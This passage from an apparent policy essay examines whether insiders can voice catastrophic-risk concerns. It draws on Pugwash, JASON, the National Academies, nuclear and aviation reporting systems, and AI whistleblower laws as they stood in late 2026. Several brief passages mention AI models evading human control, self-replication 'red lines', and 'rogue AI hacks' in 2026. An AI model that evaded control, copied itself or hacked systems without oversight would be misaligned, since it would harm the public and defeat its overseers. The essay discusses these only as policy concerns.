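| Paul Christiano | Left OpenAI in 2021 | 50% | "Doom" soon after AI reaches human level |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Left OpenAI in 2024 | About 80% | AI kills everyone |
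| Evan Hubinger | Works at Anthropic | More than 10% | AI kills everyone within a decade |

Hubinger's estimate is more alarming than the survey's similar figure because it covers only ten years and only the worst outcome. Kokotajlo's is the highest in the table, and he is no longer at a company. These estimates are weak evidence about the average employee, since unusually worried people are also unusually likely to publish a number.

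Alexander also treats Hinton as an expert unaffiliated with a major AI company, although Hinton worked at Google until 2023. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun for work on deep learning, is a better example. LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried, so someone can run an AI company without sounding alarmed.

Alexander's second argument is that some company leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic discussed the danger of superintelligence in a recorded debate in October 2013, when he had no job in the technology industry. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed yet, so he can't have invented the fear then to sell their products. In 2017, as an ordinary OpenAI employee, he talked on a podcast about getting AI organizations to cooperate on safety.

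This is strong evidence that Amodei's basic worry is sincere, but weaker evidence about the companies' public statements today. A company's leaders can sincerely believe something and still choose when to mention it, how much to emphasize it, and which policy to recommend as a result. Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, and Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public the next month. The timing may well be a coincidence, since that summer's hacking incidents had alarmed the whole industry, but we can't determine that from what he believed in 2013.

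The remedies people propose are more informative. Someone who wanted governments to protect large AI companies from competition would ask for rules that large companies could meet and small ones couldn't. The temporary ban Coxon suggested would hurt the large companies most. Amodei's proposed slowdown, which would not halt training, suits Anthropic better. It could also be the right policy, so its benefit to Anthropic is only a reason to look for other evidence. Marketing is the least plausible motive for former employees who gave up shares to speak.

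Selection also weakens comparisons between company staff and academics. Anthropic attracts people who already worry about AI, and an academic who thinks the subject is silly is unlikely to apply to its safety team. This could make company staff more alarmed than academics even if working at a company made people calmer. A better study would ask researchers for their estimates while they were students, and again after some had joined companies and others had stayed in universities. If the two groups started out equally worried and the company staff became less worried, that would suggest motivated reasoning, though they might also have learned something reassuring.

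The marketing theory and the theory that companies silence their staff may each be partly right about different statements. If so, outsiders would hear too much general alarm and too little about particular failures.

### Speech about catastrophic risk

None of the workplace studies measured what employees say about catastrophic risk.

| Study | Where people spoke | What they spoke about |
| --- | --- | --- |
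| Sockin and colleagues | Anonymous review website | Working conditions |
| Holstead and colleagues | The press | Misconduct and other non-financial news |
| Call and colleagues | Regulators, courts or the press | False financial reports |
| Heese and Pérez-Cavazos | Safety regulator | Workplace hazards |
| Dey and colleagues | Court | Fraud against the government |

Most of these people described something that had already happened and that an inspector or accountant could often check. An AI researcher who expects a disaster in five years has no injured worker or false invoice to show. People who report a hazard at work may also be protecting themselves, while a warning about a pandemic or a nuclear war mostly benefits others. Both differences should make experts less willing to speak about catastrophic risk than the studies imply, unless the number of lives at stake outweighs these differences.

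The studies therefore give good reason to think that contracts and the cost of dismissal affect what employees say, and weaker reason to think that shares do. They can't show how large any of these effects would be in a weapons laboratory, a virology institute or an AI company.

OpenAI's decision to release former staff from their nondisparagement agreements in May 2024 might allow a direct estimate of how such agreements affect what people say about catastrophic risk. Researchers could collect all public statements on the subject by people who had already left OpenAI, from the year before the release and the year after. They could have readers who didn't know the dates score the statements, then do the same for former staff of another company. Anthropic would be a poor choice because it began removing its own clauses that June. Google DeepMind would be better because it kept its lifetime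 ban for some British staff until 2026. The researchers would still have to separate the effect of the release from the effect of the scandal that caused it, which gave OpenAI's former staff a new grievance.

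## Pugwash, JASON and other forums for expert dissent

Since the 1950s, scientists have set up forums where insiders could disagree with governments without losing their jobs or clearances. Three have records long enough to judge. At the Pugwash conferences, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in private. JASON is a group of academics, most with security clearances, who advise the US government. The US National Academies write reports for government agencies and usually publish them.

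### From a manifesto to a meeting

On July 9, 1955, the philosopher Bertrand Russell read out a statement in London warning that hydrogen bombs had put humanity in danger. Its eleven signers asked scientists to meet and discuss what to do. Albert Einstein had signed it shortly before his death that April, and nine of the signers had won Nobel Prizes, according to Kraft and Sachse's *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy* (2020). One signer, the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, led the communist-dominated World Peace Council, but Russell couldn't get any Soviet scientist to sign.

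The meeting took two years to arrange. Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American industrialist, paid for it and hosted it in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia. Twenty-two scientists came in July 1957, four of them from the Soviet Union. Joseph Rotblat, who had left the wartime bomb project, helped organize the meeting and was secretary general of the Pugwash conferences until 1973.

A committee of five, formed that December, wrote the working rules and chose whom to invite, often on the recommendation of past participants. Participants came as individuals, "representing nobody but ourselves", as Rotblat put it. They circulated papers in advance and met in private for three to five days. Afterward they could use what they had heard but could not reveal who had said it. The committee also set aside small rooms for unplanned talks and arranged picnics and concerts, so a physicist could suggest a concession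 over lunch without committing a government to it.

Pugwash had no formal membership, and attending one year did not guarantee an invitation the next, so the committee could drop people without expelling them. In the early 1960s it came to regard Russell, the chemist Linus Pauling and the physicist Leo Szilard as troublesome, and all three became less involved. For scientists who valued these meetings, an invitation was another kind of access they could lose.

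### Paying for independence

Each national group raised its own travel money and sent a share to the London office. Paul Rubinson, who studied the American group's letters for a chapter in Kraft and Sachse, found that the group was short of money for most of the 1960s. It had stopped taking Eaton's money because his friendship with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had become an embarrassment. In 1963 it approached about thirty foundations, and most refused. It wanted $50,000 a year and usually raised about half that.

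Some donors wanted influence over the group. When it asked the Ford Foundation to help pay for a 1961 conference in Vermont, Ford's representatives suggested replacing the group's leader, the biophysicist Eugene Rabinowitch, with someone more "reliable". The group kept Rabinowitch, and Ford paid anyway.

In 1967 the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had been secretly funding many student and cultural organizations. Bernard Feld, the physicist who chaired the American group, reassured colleagues that the CIA's front foundations had all turned Pugwash down. Rabinowitch was less sure, because he remembered that $3,500 might have come from a fund that had passed on CIA money, though perhaps before the fund began doing so.

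### How much Pugwash did for the test ban

Ideas from the Pugwash conferences reached governments mainly through participants who knew officials. The best-documented case is Jerome Wiesner, an MIT engineer on President Eisenhower's science committee. He attended the second conference, in Quebec in 1958, and reported to the committee and the president that a ban on nuclear tests would not endanger the US. After the Moscow conference in late 1960, he told the State Department that the Soviets were willing to work with John F. Kennedy on a ban. Kennedy made him science adviser early in 1961, and the US, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a partial test ban in August 1963.

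In 1987 Wiesner wrote that his Soviet contacts had been "very important to me in my effort to achieve a nuclear test-ban". He clearly attended, reported back and later advised the president. The evidence linking his contacts to the treaty is weaker because it rests partly on his recollection 24 years later.

What he heard in Moscow may also have misled him. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and during the Senate's hearings on the treaty, conservatives accused the Soviet scientists of lying to him. The scientists may have been sincere, since they did not necessarily know what Khrushchev would decide nine months later.

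Pugwash's influence is easier to trace in one technical proposal. Governments could not agree on how to detect secret underground nuclear tests. At the 1962 Pugwash conference in London, American and Soviet participants proposed sealed automatic earthquake detectors, or "black boxes", that the host country couldn't tamper with. That December, Khrushchev offered Kennedy three such stations on Soviet soil. The offer is good evidence of influence because it came within months of a proposal whose origin is known. But the two governments still disagreed about how many inspections to allow, and the 1963 treaty avoided the problem by leaving underground tests legal.

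Many other factors pushed the leaders toward a treaty, including the Cuban missile crisis and public alarm about fallout. Pugwash also wasn't the only private channel, since the magazine editor Norman Cousins carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev.

*Unarmed Forces*, by the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, argues against the view that movements like Pugwash had a negligible influence. Researching the Soviet side in Moscow's archives, he found a 1972 memo by Mikhail Millionshchikov, the head of the Soviet Pugwash group. Evangelista's slides for a later talk, *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (2023), list six agreements that Millionshchikov traced to Pugwash proposals, including the test ban and the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses.

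Millionshchikov wrote this to try to justify continued government support for his group, as Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019) point out in *Article Review Forum No. 852*. People asking for money tend to claim too much credit. The slides also name other causes of Soviet-American cooperation, such as rough equality in nuclear forces and the cost of the arms race. According to interview notes in Russian Peace and Democracy's *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*, the Soviet archives held less than one might hope.

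Better archives might not settle how much Pugwash influenced the treaty. Its leaders preferred to do sensitive business by telephone or in person, partly because they worried about spies. This confidentiality helped people speak openly, but it also left historians with little record of what they said. From the evidence, I think Pugwash probably helped persuade one well-placed American that a deal was possible, but nobody has shown that the treaty depended on it.

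### How freely the delegates spoke

Communist governments chose delegates for political reliability, briefed them before each conference and questioned them afterward. They were unlikely to pick someone like Andrei Sakharov, whom officials had shut out of secret work. Chinese scientists attended several early conferences, but their government kept them away from 1960 until 1985. Western governments also interfered, as when NATO countries' travel restrictions kept East German scientists out of the 1962 conference in London.

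But the delegates' closeness to their government was also why Americans wanted to talk to them. Evangelista calls this the "paradox of state strength". Soviet scientists had easier access to their leaders than Western scientists had to theirs, but less freedom to criticize them. American participants who thought missile defenses would speed up the arms race needed listeners whom the Kremlin trusted. They worked hard to convince their Soviet colleagues, and the Soviet government eventually accepted limits on them.

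Steven Muller, a political scientist who assessed Pugwash in 1967, thought that Soviet delegates used the conferences for propaganda but that the small working groups still produced useful discussion. If he was right, the same people spoke more frankly to a smaller audience.

Western delegates also had reasons to be careful. In 1964 a conference at Karlovy Vary, in Czechoslovakia, issued a statement noting that one working group opposed a US plan for a shared NATO nuclear force. Llewellyn Thompson, the State Department's ambassador at large for Soviet affairs, wrote to Feld that the conference had given a "one-sided endorsement of Soviet policies". President Johnson had already declined to send the customary greeting.

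Feld held back at the next conference, in Venice in April 1965. He told Rabinowitch that he had taken "much more of the 'establishment' attitude than I would normally have taken", because he felt that many people in Washington were treating the conference as a test. This private explanation, written within weeks of the conference, is unusually direct evidence that the prospect of losing access changes what experts say. Feld was afraid of losing officials' attention, not his professorship at MIT, which nobody had threatened.

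His caution achieved little. Thompson also complained about the Venice statements, and Johnson sent no greeting to the next conference. American participants did not always hold back, either. A later conference in Nice called for US forces to leave Vietnam completely.

The public learned very little from this. In September 1972, 15 years after the conferences began, Viscount Monck asked in the British House of Lords "where or what is 'Pugwash'?", and the minister who answered admitted that he had been trying to find out how it got its name. Pugwash did publish statements, and Rabinowitch edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which reported on its work, but readers of either could not learn what any particular weapons scientist had privately conceded. Open sessions might have been no better, since delegates who knew their governments would read every word would probably have made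 speeches instead of talking candidly.

Richard Garwin, who attended the Pugwash conferences, wrote in 1967 that they had "accomplished almost nothing". In the same letter, he acknowledged that they had educated people, "some of whom are very important".

### Professors with clearances

JASON also gives its advice in secret, but to one government. According to Physics Today's *JASON Courts New Sponsor After DARPA Cancels Contract*, the group began in 1960 and has 40 to 50 scientists, who spend six weeks each summer in La Jolla, California, working on problems that federal agencies bring them. Nearly all have university jobs, and existing members choose new members.

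Both arrangements make it easier to deliver bad news. A professor who tells the Air Force that its new weapon won't work still has a university salary. An agency that wants a more favorable assessment the next year can't simply add the weapon's supporters to the group.

In 1995 JASON studied whether the US needed nuclear tests to keep its weapons reliable, a question Ray Kidder had tried to answer from inside Livermore. Sidney Drell chaired the study, and Garwin and several experienced weapons designers took part. They concluded that the US could have high confidence in its existing weapons and that very small tests would add little to that confidence. Within days President Clinton announced that he would seek a ban on all nuclear test explosions. The timing is better evidence of influence than most advisory groups have, though Clinton had other advisers who favored a ban.

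JASON published a summary of that study, but sponsors can keep JASON's reports secret. In 1967 four scientists, including Freeman Dyson and Steven Weinberg, examined the use of tactical nuclear weapons in Vietnam and warned that it could be disastrous for the US. The public could not read their report for about 35 years. The Nautilus Institute, which obtained the report, notes that there is no comprehensive list of JASON's members and that professors rarely mention the work on their résumés. A newspaper reader therefore can't easily tell whether a physicist who comments on missile defense has seen the secret studies.

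### Two canceled contracts

JASON nearly ended because it insisted on choosing its own members. In late 2001 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which held JASON's contract, insisted that the group admit two Silicon Valley executives and an engineer. JASON refused, saying they did not meet its standards. DARPA then called the group too focused on physics and canceled the contract, according to Physics Today's *JASON Back in Business with New Defense Contract*.

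DARPA had reason to think JASON relied too heavily on physicists. The Nautilus Institute counted 19 non-physicists in a group of about 50, so roughly three in five members were physicists, at a time when the government needed more advice on biology and computing. But JASON could have recruited more biologists without letting a sponsor choose them. If JASON had let DARPA place three people, any agency expecting an awkward study could have asked for the same.

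Another Pentagon office took over the contract later in 2002. Steven Koonin, who chaired JASON, said that "our membership integrity remains intact".

JASON had several paying customers throughout the dispute, but this did not protect it, because the other agencies' money depended on its main contract with DARPA. The Pentagon supplied about $1.5 million a year, and Physics Today reported that a new contract would let other agencies bring the total to about $3.5 million. By canceling, DARPA endangered the other agencies' studies as well as its own. According to AIP (2002), Representative Rush Holt, a physicist, warned fellow members of Congress that JASON needed a decision by April 1 to hold its spring meeting.

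The same weakness reappeared in 2019. At a House hearing on April 9, Representative Jim Cooper asked the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after US warheads, whether she knew that the Pentagon had "summarily terminated" JASON's contract. *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel* (Aftergood, 2019) reports that she knew the Pentagon had taken some action and had asked her staff to find out more. The Pentagon confirmed that it was ending the open-ended agreement but did not rule out asking JASON for more work (i360Gov, *Pentagon Confirms It Is Ending the JASON Advisory Contract*). Officials defended the decision as economical.

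The nuclear agency then arranged its own contract with JASON. There seems to be no public evidence that an unwelcome report provoked either cancellation, but members could hardly have missed that a sponsor could end the arrangement without giving much of a reason. JASON survived both times because another part of the government still wanted its advice.

### How the National Academies handle sponsors

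The National Academies rely more on procedure. Congress chartered the first of them in 1863, and federal agencies pay for many of their studies. The sponsor and the Academies agree on the question, and the Academies then appoint a committee of unpaid experts. Members must disclose their financial interests and other possible sources of bias. The Academies publish the proposed names so that the public can object, and if they can't avoid appointing someone with a conflict of interest, they must say so.

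An Academies committee gathers evidence mostly in public and debates its conclusions in private, without the sponsor. Outside reviewers, whose names the committee doesn't learn until publication, then criticize the draft. The committee has to answer each comment, and a separate group checks that it has. The sponsor can't rewrite the result. A 1997 law reinforces this by barring agencies from using a committee's advice if an agency has managed or controlled the committee.

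Anonymous review lets a junior expert challenge a famous chair without fear of the consequences. It may also push committees toward cautious wording, since every strong claim brings another comment they have to answer.

A sponsor can still get around these rules. In 2007 an Academies committee finished a report on how terrorists could attack the electric grid and black out large regions for weeks or months. The Department of Homeland Security, which had paid for the report, classified all of it, and the public version did not appear until November 2012. Some details may have warranted secrecy, but the delay also kept the general warning from the public.

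A sponsor can stop a study too. In August 2017 the Interior Department, citing a review of its grants, told the Academies to halt their study of the health of people living near mountaintop coal mines, and the Academies had to end it.

The National Academies had more freedom when they used their own money, because no agency could cancel a study it had not ordered. In 2025, while the Environmental Protection Agency was preparing to withdraw its finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, they paid for their own review of the evidence.

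### Whether the AI forums have the same protections

| Forum | Participants' main income | Who chooses them | Who pays for the forum | What the public sees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pugwash | Mostly universities and institutes | A committee; communist states chose their own delegates | Foundations, academies, individuals | Statements, but not who said what |
| JASON | Mostly universities | Existing members | US agencies, largely through one contract | Some reports |
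| National Academies | Jobs elsewhere | The Academies, after public comment | Agencies, sometimes the Academies | Full reports, unless classified |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Mostly universities and institutes | The organizers | Mainly philanthropy | Signed joint statements |
| International AI Safety Report | Mostly universities and institutes | The chair picks writers; governments nominate advisers | Mainly the UK government | The full report |

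The older forums' troubles suggest four useful protections: participants who have other income, control over membership, more than one sponsor, and a right to publish. Having several sponsors protects a forum best when each can fund it independently. A right to publish protects the public more than the experts, who may speak more freely in secret.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety resemble Pugwash most closely. Scientists from China and the West first met in England in October 2023. In Beijing the following March, they proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval. Participants sign the statements by name, so readers can see who agreed, but not what anyone refused to sign. Chinese participants live under a government that can punish public criticism, so the old doubts about Soviet delegates apply to them to some extent.

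The International AI Safety Report is closer to an Academies study. Governments commissioned it after a 2023 summit in Britain, and Yoshua Bengio chairs it. About a hundred experts contribute, and some 30 countries and international bodies nominate members of an advisory panel. Governments and companies can comment on drafts, but the independent writers have the final say over the content. The 2026 edition came out even though the US declined to back it, which is fairly good evidence that no single government can block the report. Continuing without Britain would be harder, because it provides the staff who run the report.

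Both forums have most of the four protections but lack the inside knowledge that made JASON useful. The AI Safety Report summarizes published research, and few participants in the dialogues can examine a company's unreleased models. A professor in either forum can speak frankly about AI without much fear of losing access, partly because the professor has little access to begin with. An engineer at an AI company who has seen a worrying test result can't put it into the report unless someone publishes it first.

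An AI version of JASON would need academics who could examine unreleased models and confidential test results, then return to their university jobs. They may be harder to find than in 1960, because many leading AI professors also consult for AI companies, hold shares in them or need their computing power, so a university salary no longer guarantees independence. A second sponsor would also help less. When DARPA stopped sponsoring JASON, another Pentagon office could give it access to the same secrets, but a new sponsor could not give an AI group access to OpenAI's unreleased models without OpenAI's permission.

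## Laws and reporting systems that protect experts who speak

An engineer at an AI company who sees a worrying test result could take it to a regulator or a journalist. In most of the US, the law protects the engineer's job only if the result points to lawbreaking. California's general whistleblower law, for example, covers employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation, either to the government or to someone at the company who can deal with it. But a company might not break any law by releasing a model that could help someone make a weapon.

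### The test for federal employees

US federal employees have broader protection. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers them if they reasonably believe they are revealing a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", even if nobody has broken a law. They can tell a journalist, unless the information is classified or a statute forbids its release.

Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, relied on this test. In 2003 he told a reporter that the government planned to take marshals off some long flights to save on hotel costs, days after it had warned of a hijacking plot. The Transportation Security Administration dismissed him in 2006 for revealing sensitive information. In 2015, nearly nine years after his dismissal, the Supreme Court ruled for him by 7 votes to 2 because only the agency's own regulations had banned the disclosure.

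Courts applying the test consider how likely, how imminent and how severe the harm is. A warning that a future AI model could escape human control describes a very severe harm, but it would be weak on the other two factors because nobody can say with much confidence how likely the escape is or when it would happen. Even this broader test may therefore suit a warning about a cracked reactor pipe better than a forecast.

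### Clearances and the *Egan* decision

An agency can often get around job protections by taking away an expert's security clearance. The Navy dismissed Thomas Egan, a laborer at a submarine base, after denying him a clearance because of his criminal record and past drinking. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled 5–3 that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not judge whether the denial was justified. The board could check only whether the job needed a clearance, whether the Navy had followed its procedures and whether it could have moved Egan to another post.

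Egan was not a whistleblower, but the Supreme Court's ruling in his case created a gap in whistleblower protection. If an agency dismisses a weapons physicist for reporting a danger, the Merit Systems Protection Board can examine the reason. But if the agency first revokes the physicist's clearance and then cites the lack of one as grounds for dismissal, the board can't examine why the clearance was revoked.

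In 2012, President Obama issued a directive that barred agencies from using security clearances to punish employees for protected disclosures. Congress put similar protection into law in 2014. An employee who loses an internal appeal can ask for a review by a panel of three inspectors general, the officials who investigate their own agencies. The panel can recommend restoring the clearance, but the head of the agency makes the final decision, and the employee still can't get a court to rule on whether the revocation was retaliation.

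These rules cover reports to supervisors, inspectors general and Congress. They would not clearly cover someone like James Doyle, who lost his job at Los Alamos after publishing an article rather than reporting misconduct.

### How the nuclear regulator handles disagreement

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees US civilian reactors, has had a procedure since 1980 for staff who think it has made a mistake. An engineer files a "differing professional opinion", and a manager appoints a review panel. The panel usually has three people, and the engineer can suggest one of them. A senior official decides after reading the panel's report, and the engineer can appeal. The agency aims to reach the first decision within 120 days.

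Michael Peck, formerly the senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, filed an opinion in July 2013. New research on nearby faults suggested an earthquake could shake the plant harder than its license allowed for, and he wanted it closed until the owner showed that the equipment would survive. The agency rejected his final appeal in September 2014. It then published the case file, but the Associated Press had already obtained and reported his objection. Peck still worked for the agency, as an instructor.

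The procedure gave him a detailed answer that outsiders could check. But the officials who judged his objection worked for the agency whose decision he was disputing, and a plant with a real flaw could have run throughout the dispute.

Some staff have bypassed the procedure. In February 2016, seven of the agency's electrical engineers used a petition process meant for the public to demand action on a wiring weakness at almost every US reactor. They had a formal channel but chose to petition their own employer as private citizens, so they probably didn't expect much from it.

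### Confidential reports from pilots

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. A United crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly survived. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over the reports in 1976. Its staff remove names and other identifying details before adding a report to a public database.

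The FAA also offers limited immunity. It may still record a violation, but it won't fine or suspend a pilot who reported to NASA within ten days, provided that the violation was accidental, involved no crime or crash, and was the pilot's first in five years. NASA has received more than two million reports, an average of over 100 a day. The reports can show that a mistake happens, but not how often, because reporting is voluntary.

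The immunity for pilots who report mistakes works because they fear the FAA, and the FAA can promise not to punish them. An AI engineer who objects to a launch has usually made no mistake and fears the company, and a regulator's promise doesn't bind the company. Removing names from reports would also protect the engineer less. Perhaps a dozen people have seen a particular safety test, so the person who reported it would be easier to identify than a pilot who misread a chart that thousands of others might have misread too. This kind of reporting system would suit AI companies better for accidents and near misses, where staff may be hiding their own errors.

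### Doubts that came out under oath

Experts sometimes reveal what they think only when they have to answer questions in court or at a hearing. A contract can't lawfully stop a witness from giving court-ordered testimony, and a witness who would never volunteer a criticism may be unwilling to lie about it.

In January 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission opened hearings on the emergency systems that flood a reactor with water if a pipe breaks. In small-scale tests in Idaho, most of the water had missed the model core. The commission had issued interim safety rules anyway and wanted to settle objections to them in a single proceeding.

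Lawyers for a coalition of environmental groups cross-examined the experts and brought out that two members of the commission's own staff, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, had warned in a 1971 memo that nobody understood the systems well enough to license reactors on that basis. Philip Rittenhouse, a researcher at the Oak Ridge laboratory, named colleagues who shared his reservations. The hearings ran into the following year and filled more than 22,000 pages. In December 1973, the commission issued stricter final rules, which lowered the maximum permitted temperature of the fuel's metal casing in an accident from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit.

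The 1971 memo is the kind of evidence that can show whether experts changed their minds or became freer to speak. Rosen and Colmar had their doubts before anyone questioned them, so the hearings revealed doubts they already had.

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI over its departure from its nonprofit origins produced similar evidence. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, had said little in public about why the board briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. In a deposition on October 1, 2025, he testified that he had written the directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He had sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak.

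Sutskever also admitted that much of the memo relied on what another executive, Mira Murati, had told him, which readers of a leaked memo might not have learned. But the memo was mainly about Altman's honesty as a manager, not about a dangerous model, and it became public two years later only because Musk had sued. The parties to a lawsuit choose the questions, so a witness who knows of an unrelated danger may never have to mention it.

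### Rules for AI company staff in late 2026

Legislators can directly protect people who report dangers that break no law, as US law does for federal employees. They can also require companies to manage dangers properly, so that anyone who reports carelessness is reporting a violation of the law. The rules for AI staff use both methods.

| Rule | Who it protects | What they can report | To whom | Remedy | Status |
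| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Staff responsible for serious safety incidents | Catastrophic risks; breaches of the act | Attorney general, federal authorities, some people in the company | Lawsuit, court order, legal fees | In force since January 2026 |
| EU whistleblower directive | Workers, contractors, former staff, some relatives | Breaches of the EU's AI Act | Company, authorities, AI Office; the public in some cases | Set by each country; employer must justify a dismissal | Covers the AI Act since August 2026 |
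| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US) | AI company employees | Substantial and specific dangers; lawbreaking | Company, federal officials, Congress | Reinstatement, back pay, damages | Introduced May 2025 |
| UK Employment Rights Act | Workers | Likely danger to health or safety; lawbreaking | Employer, regulators; the press under strict conditions | Compensation without a cap | In force |
| UK changes to NDAs | Crime victims; workers who experience or see harassment | Crime; harassment | Anyone, for crime victims | The secrecy clause is void | From January 2027 |

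SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, from the legal research institute LawAI, points out that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify. New York's general law, by contrast, can protect someone who reports a danger that threatens only one person.

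SB 53's protection for reporting catastrophic risks also covers only employees who assess, manage or address the risk of "critical safety incidents". It isn't clear whether that means most of a company's security and safety staff or only a small team. Other employees can still report violations of the law, which LawAI thinks matters more than it sounds because SB 53 makes it unlawful for a large company to break its own published safety policy. Any employee can therefore report such a violation. But violations of a vague policy are hard to identify.

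The law doesn't protect contractors or outside evaluators, although companies rely on both for safety testing. It applies only to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In January 2026 only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to qualify, so a safety researcher at Anthropic couldn't have been sure of being covered.

In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) blames late amendments for narrowing who qualifies for protection and weakening the safeguards. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) is also critical but credits the law with making companies tell staff about their rights. The law also requires large companies to run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and normally inform directors every quarter. If OpenAI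 had had such a channel in 2023 and staff had trusted it, its directors might have learned of staff worries without a disappearing email.

California's SB 53 did not apply to its first big test, the summer's OpenAI hack, according to Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). Scott Wiener, the law's sponsor, calls this gap a mistake. Among other limits, the law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. New York and Illinois also have laws on the most advanced models, covering transparency, safety policies and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

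The EU relies mainly on making carelessness about risk unlawful. Its AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", so someone who reports that a company ignored such a risk may well be reporting a breach of the law. The AI Office, which enforces these duties, opened an encrypted channel for anonymous reports in November 2025. Protection against retaliation for reporting breaches of the Act began in August 2026. It isn't clear how much this would help an engineer employed in San Francisco.

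### Bills in Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect AI company employees under roughly the same test that already applies to federal employees. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, consider Grassley's approach the strongest on offer and note that the amendment also covers contractors. They are campaigning for stronger laws, but their main argument is hard to dispute. It is unclear whether any law would have protected an OpenAI employee who foresaw the Hugging Face attack and warned a government body.

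The Great American AI Act, a House proposal released in June, has its own whistleblower section. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026) describes the proposal as a discussion draft that its sponsors wanted comments on before introducing a bill. The draft would also override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so employees in California could lose some protection if the federal replacement is weaker.

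In July the draft's sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which proposes audits and transparency reports (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). A month later Representative Suhas Subramanyam was still pressing for a committee to take up the bill in September and wanted to add rules on containing AI models (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). None of these federal proposals seems to have become law by early December 2026.

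### Britain's limits on secrecy agreements

On November 24, 2026, the British government announced that from January, NDAs could no longer silence crime victims or people who experience or see harassment at work. The announcement from the Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister calls time on abusers hiding in plain sight* (2026), does not mention AI or dangers to the public. The workplace change applies only to new agreements.

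Two days later, in a lecture in London, Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, asked for the UK NDA ban to go much further by covering existing agreements and protecting insiders who are worried about AI. Bot Mutiny's *Meta Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams Urges Burnham to Make UK NDA Ban Retrospective* (2026) quotes her argument about AI: "The people who know are on the inside." Meta, Facebook's owner, disputes the book she wrote about the company.

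Sarah Wynn-Williams could not discuss her own case in the lecture because Meta had obtained a gagging order after her book appeared. In Political Quarterly's *The Modern Memory Hole*, Hill describes how she talked around the book's subject. An arbitrator issued the order in March 2025, in the private process that many employment contracts require instead of court. Grassley's bill would stop AI companies from forcing whistleblowers into arbitration, but the British changes don't address the practice.

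British law already protects some warnings about dangers that break no law, because it covers a worker's report that someone's health or safety is likely to be at risk. A DeepMind researcher in Britain may therefore have better legal protection than a colleague in California, despite having signed a harsher contract.

### An engineer, a regulator and a newspaper

An engineer works on safety testing at OpenAI in San Francisco. The company plans to launch a model next week, and the engineer believes the model could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen. The company has followed its published safety policy and reported its test results accurately, so the launch is lawful.

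The engineer first tells California's attorney general. The state's general law doesn't protect the engineer, who isn't reporting a violation. SB 53 probably does protect the engineer, who works on serious incidents and fears one of the listed catastrophes. But the engineer needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger is specific and substantial, and the law doesn't specify how probable the harm must be. If the engineer puts the chance of an attack at 1% and the likely toll at 10,000 deaths, the expected number of deaths is 100. A court might consider that a material risk or dismiss a 1% chance as speculation.

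The attorney general may not be able to do much either. LawAI found no clear mandate for the office to step in when a company has broken no law. The report is also exempt from California's public records act, and the first anonymized summary of such reports is not due until January 2027.

The launch goes ahead, and the engineer gives an interview to a newspaper. SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect public disclosures, even of an imminent danger. If OpenAI then dismisses the engineer, the engineer can sue over the earlier report to the attorney general, but must show that the report contributed to the dismissal. OpenAI must then offer "clear and convincing" evidence that it would have dismissed the engineer anyway. OpenAI can use the interview to argue this, especially if the engineer revealed confidential test results, so the engineer may have lost much of the protection gained by reporting to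 the attorney general.

| If the engineer worked | Telling a regulator | Telling a newspaper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In California, on safety | Probably protected | Not explicitly protected |
| In California, on making models faster | Probably not protected | Probably not protected |
| In the EU | Protected if the company may have breached the AI Act | Protected after about three months without proper action, or at once if the danger is imminent |
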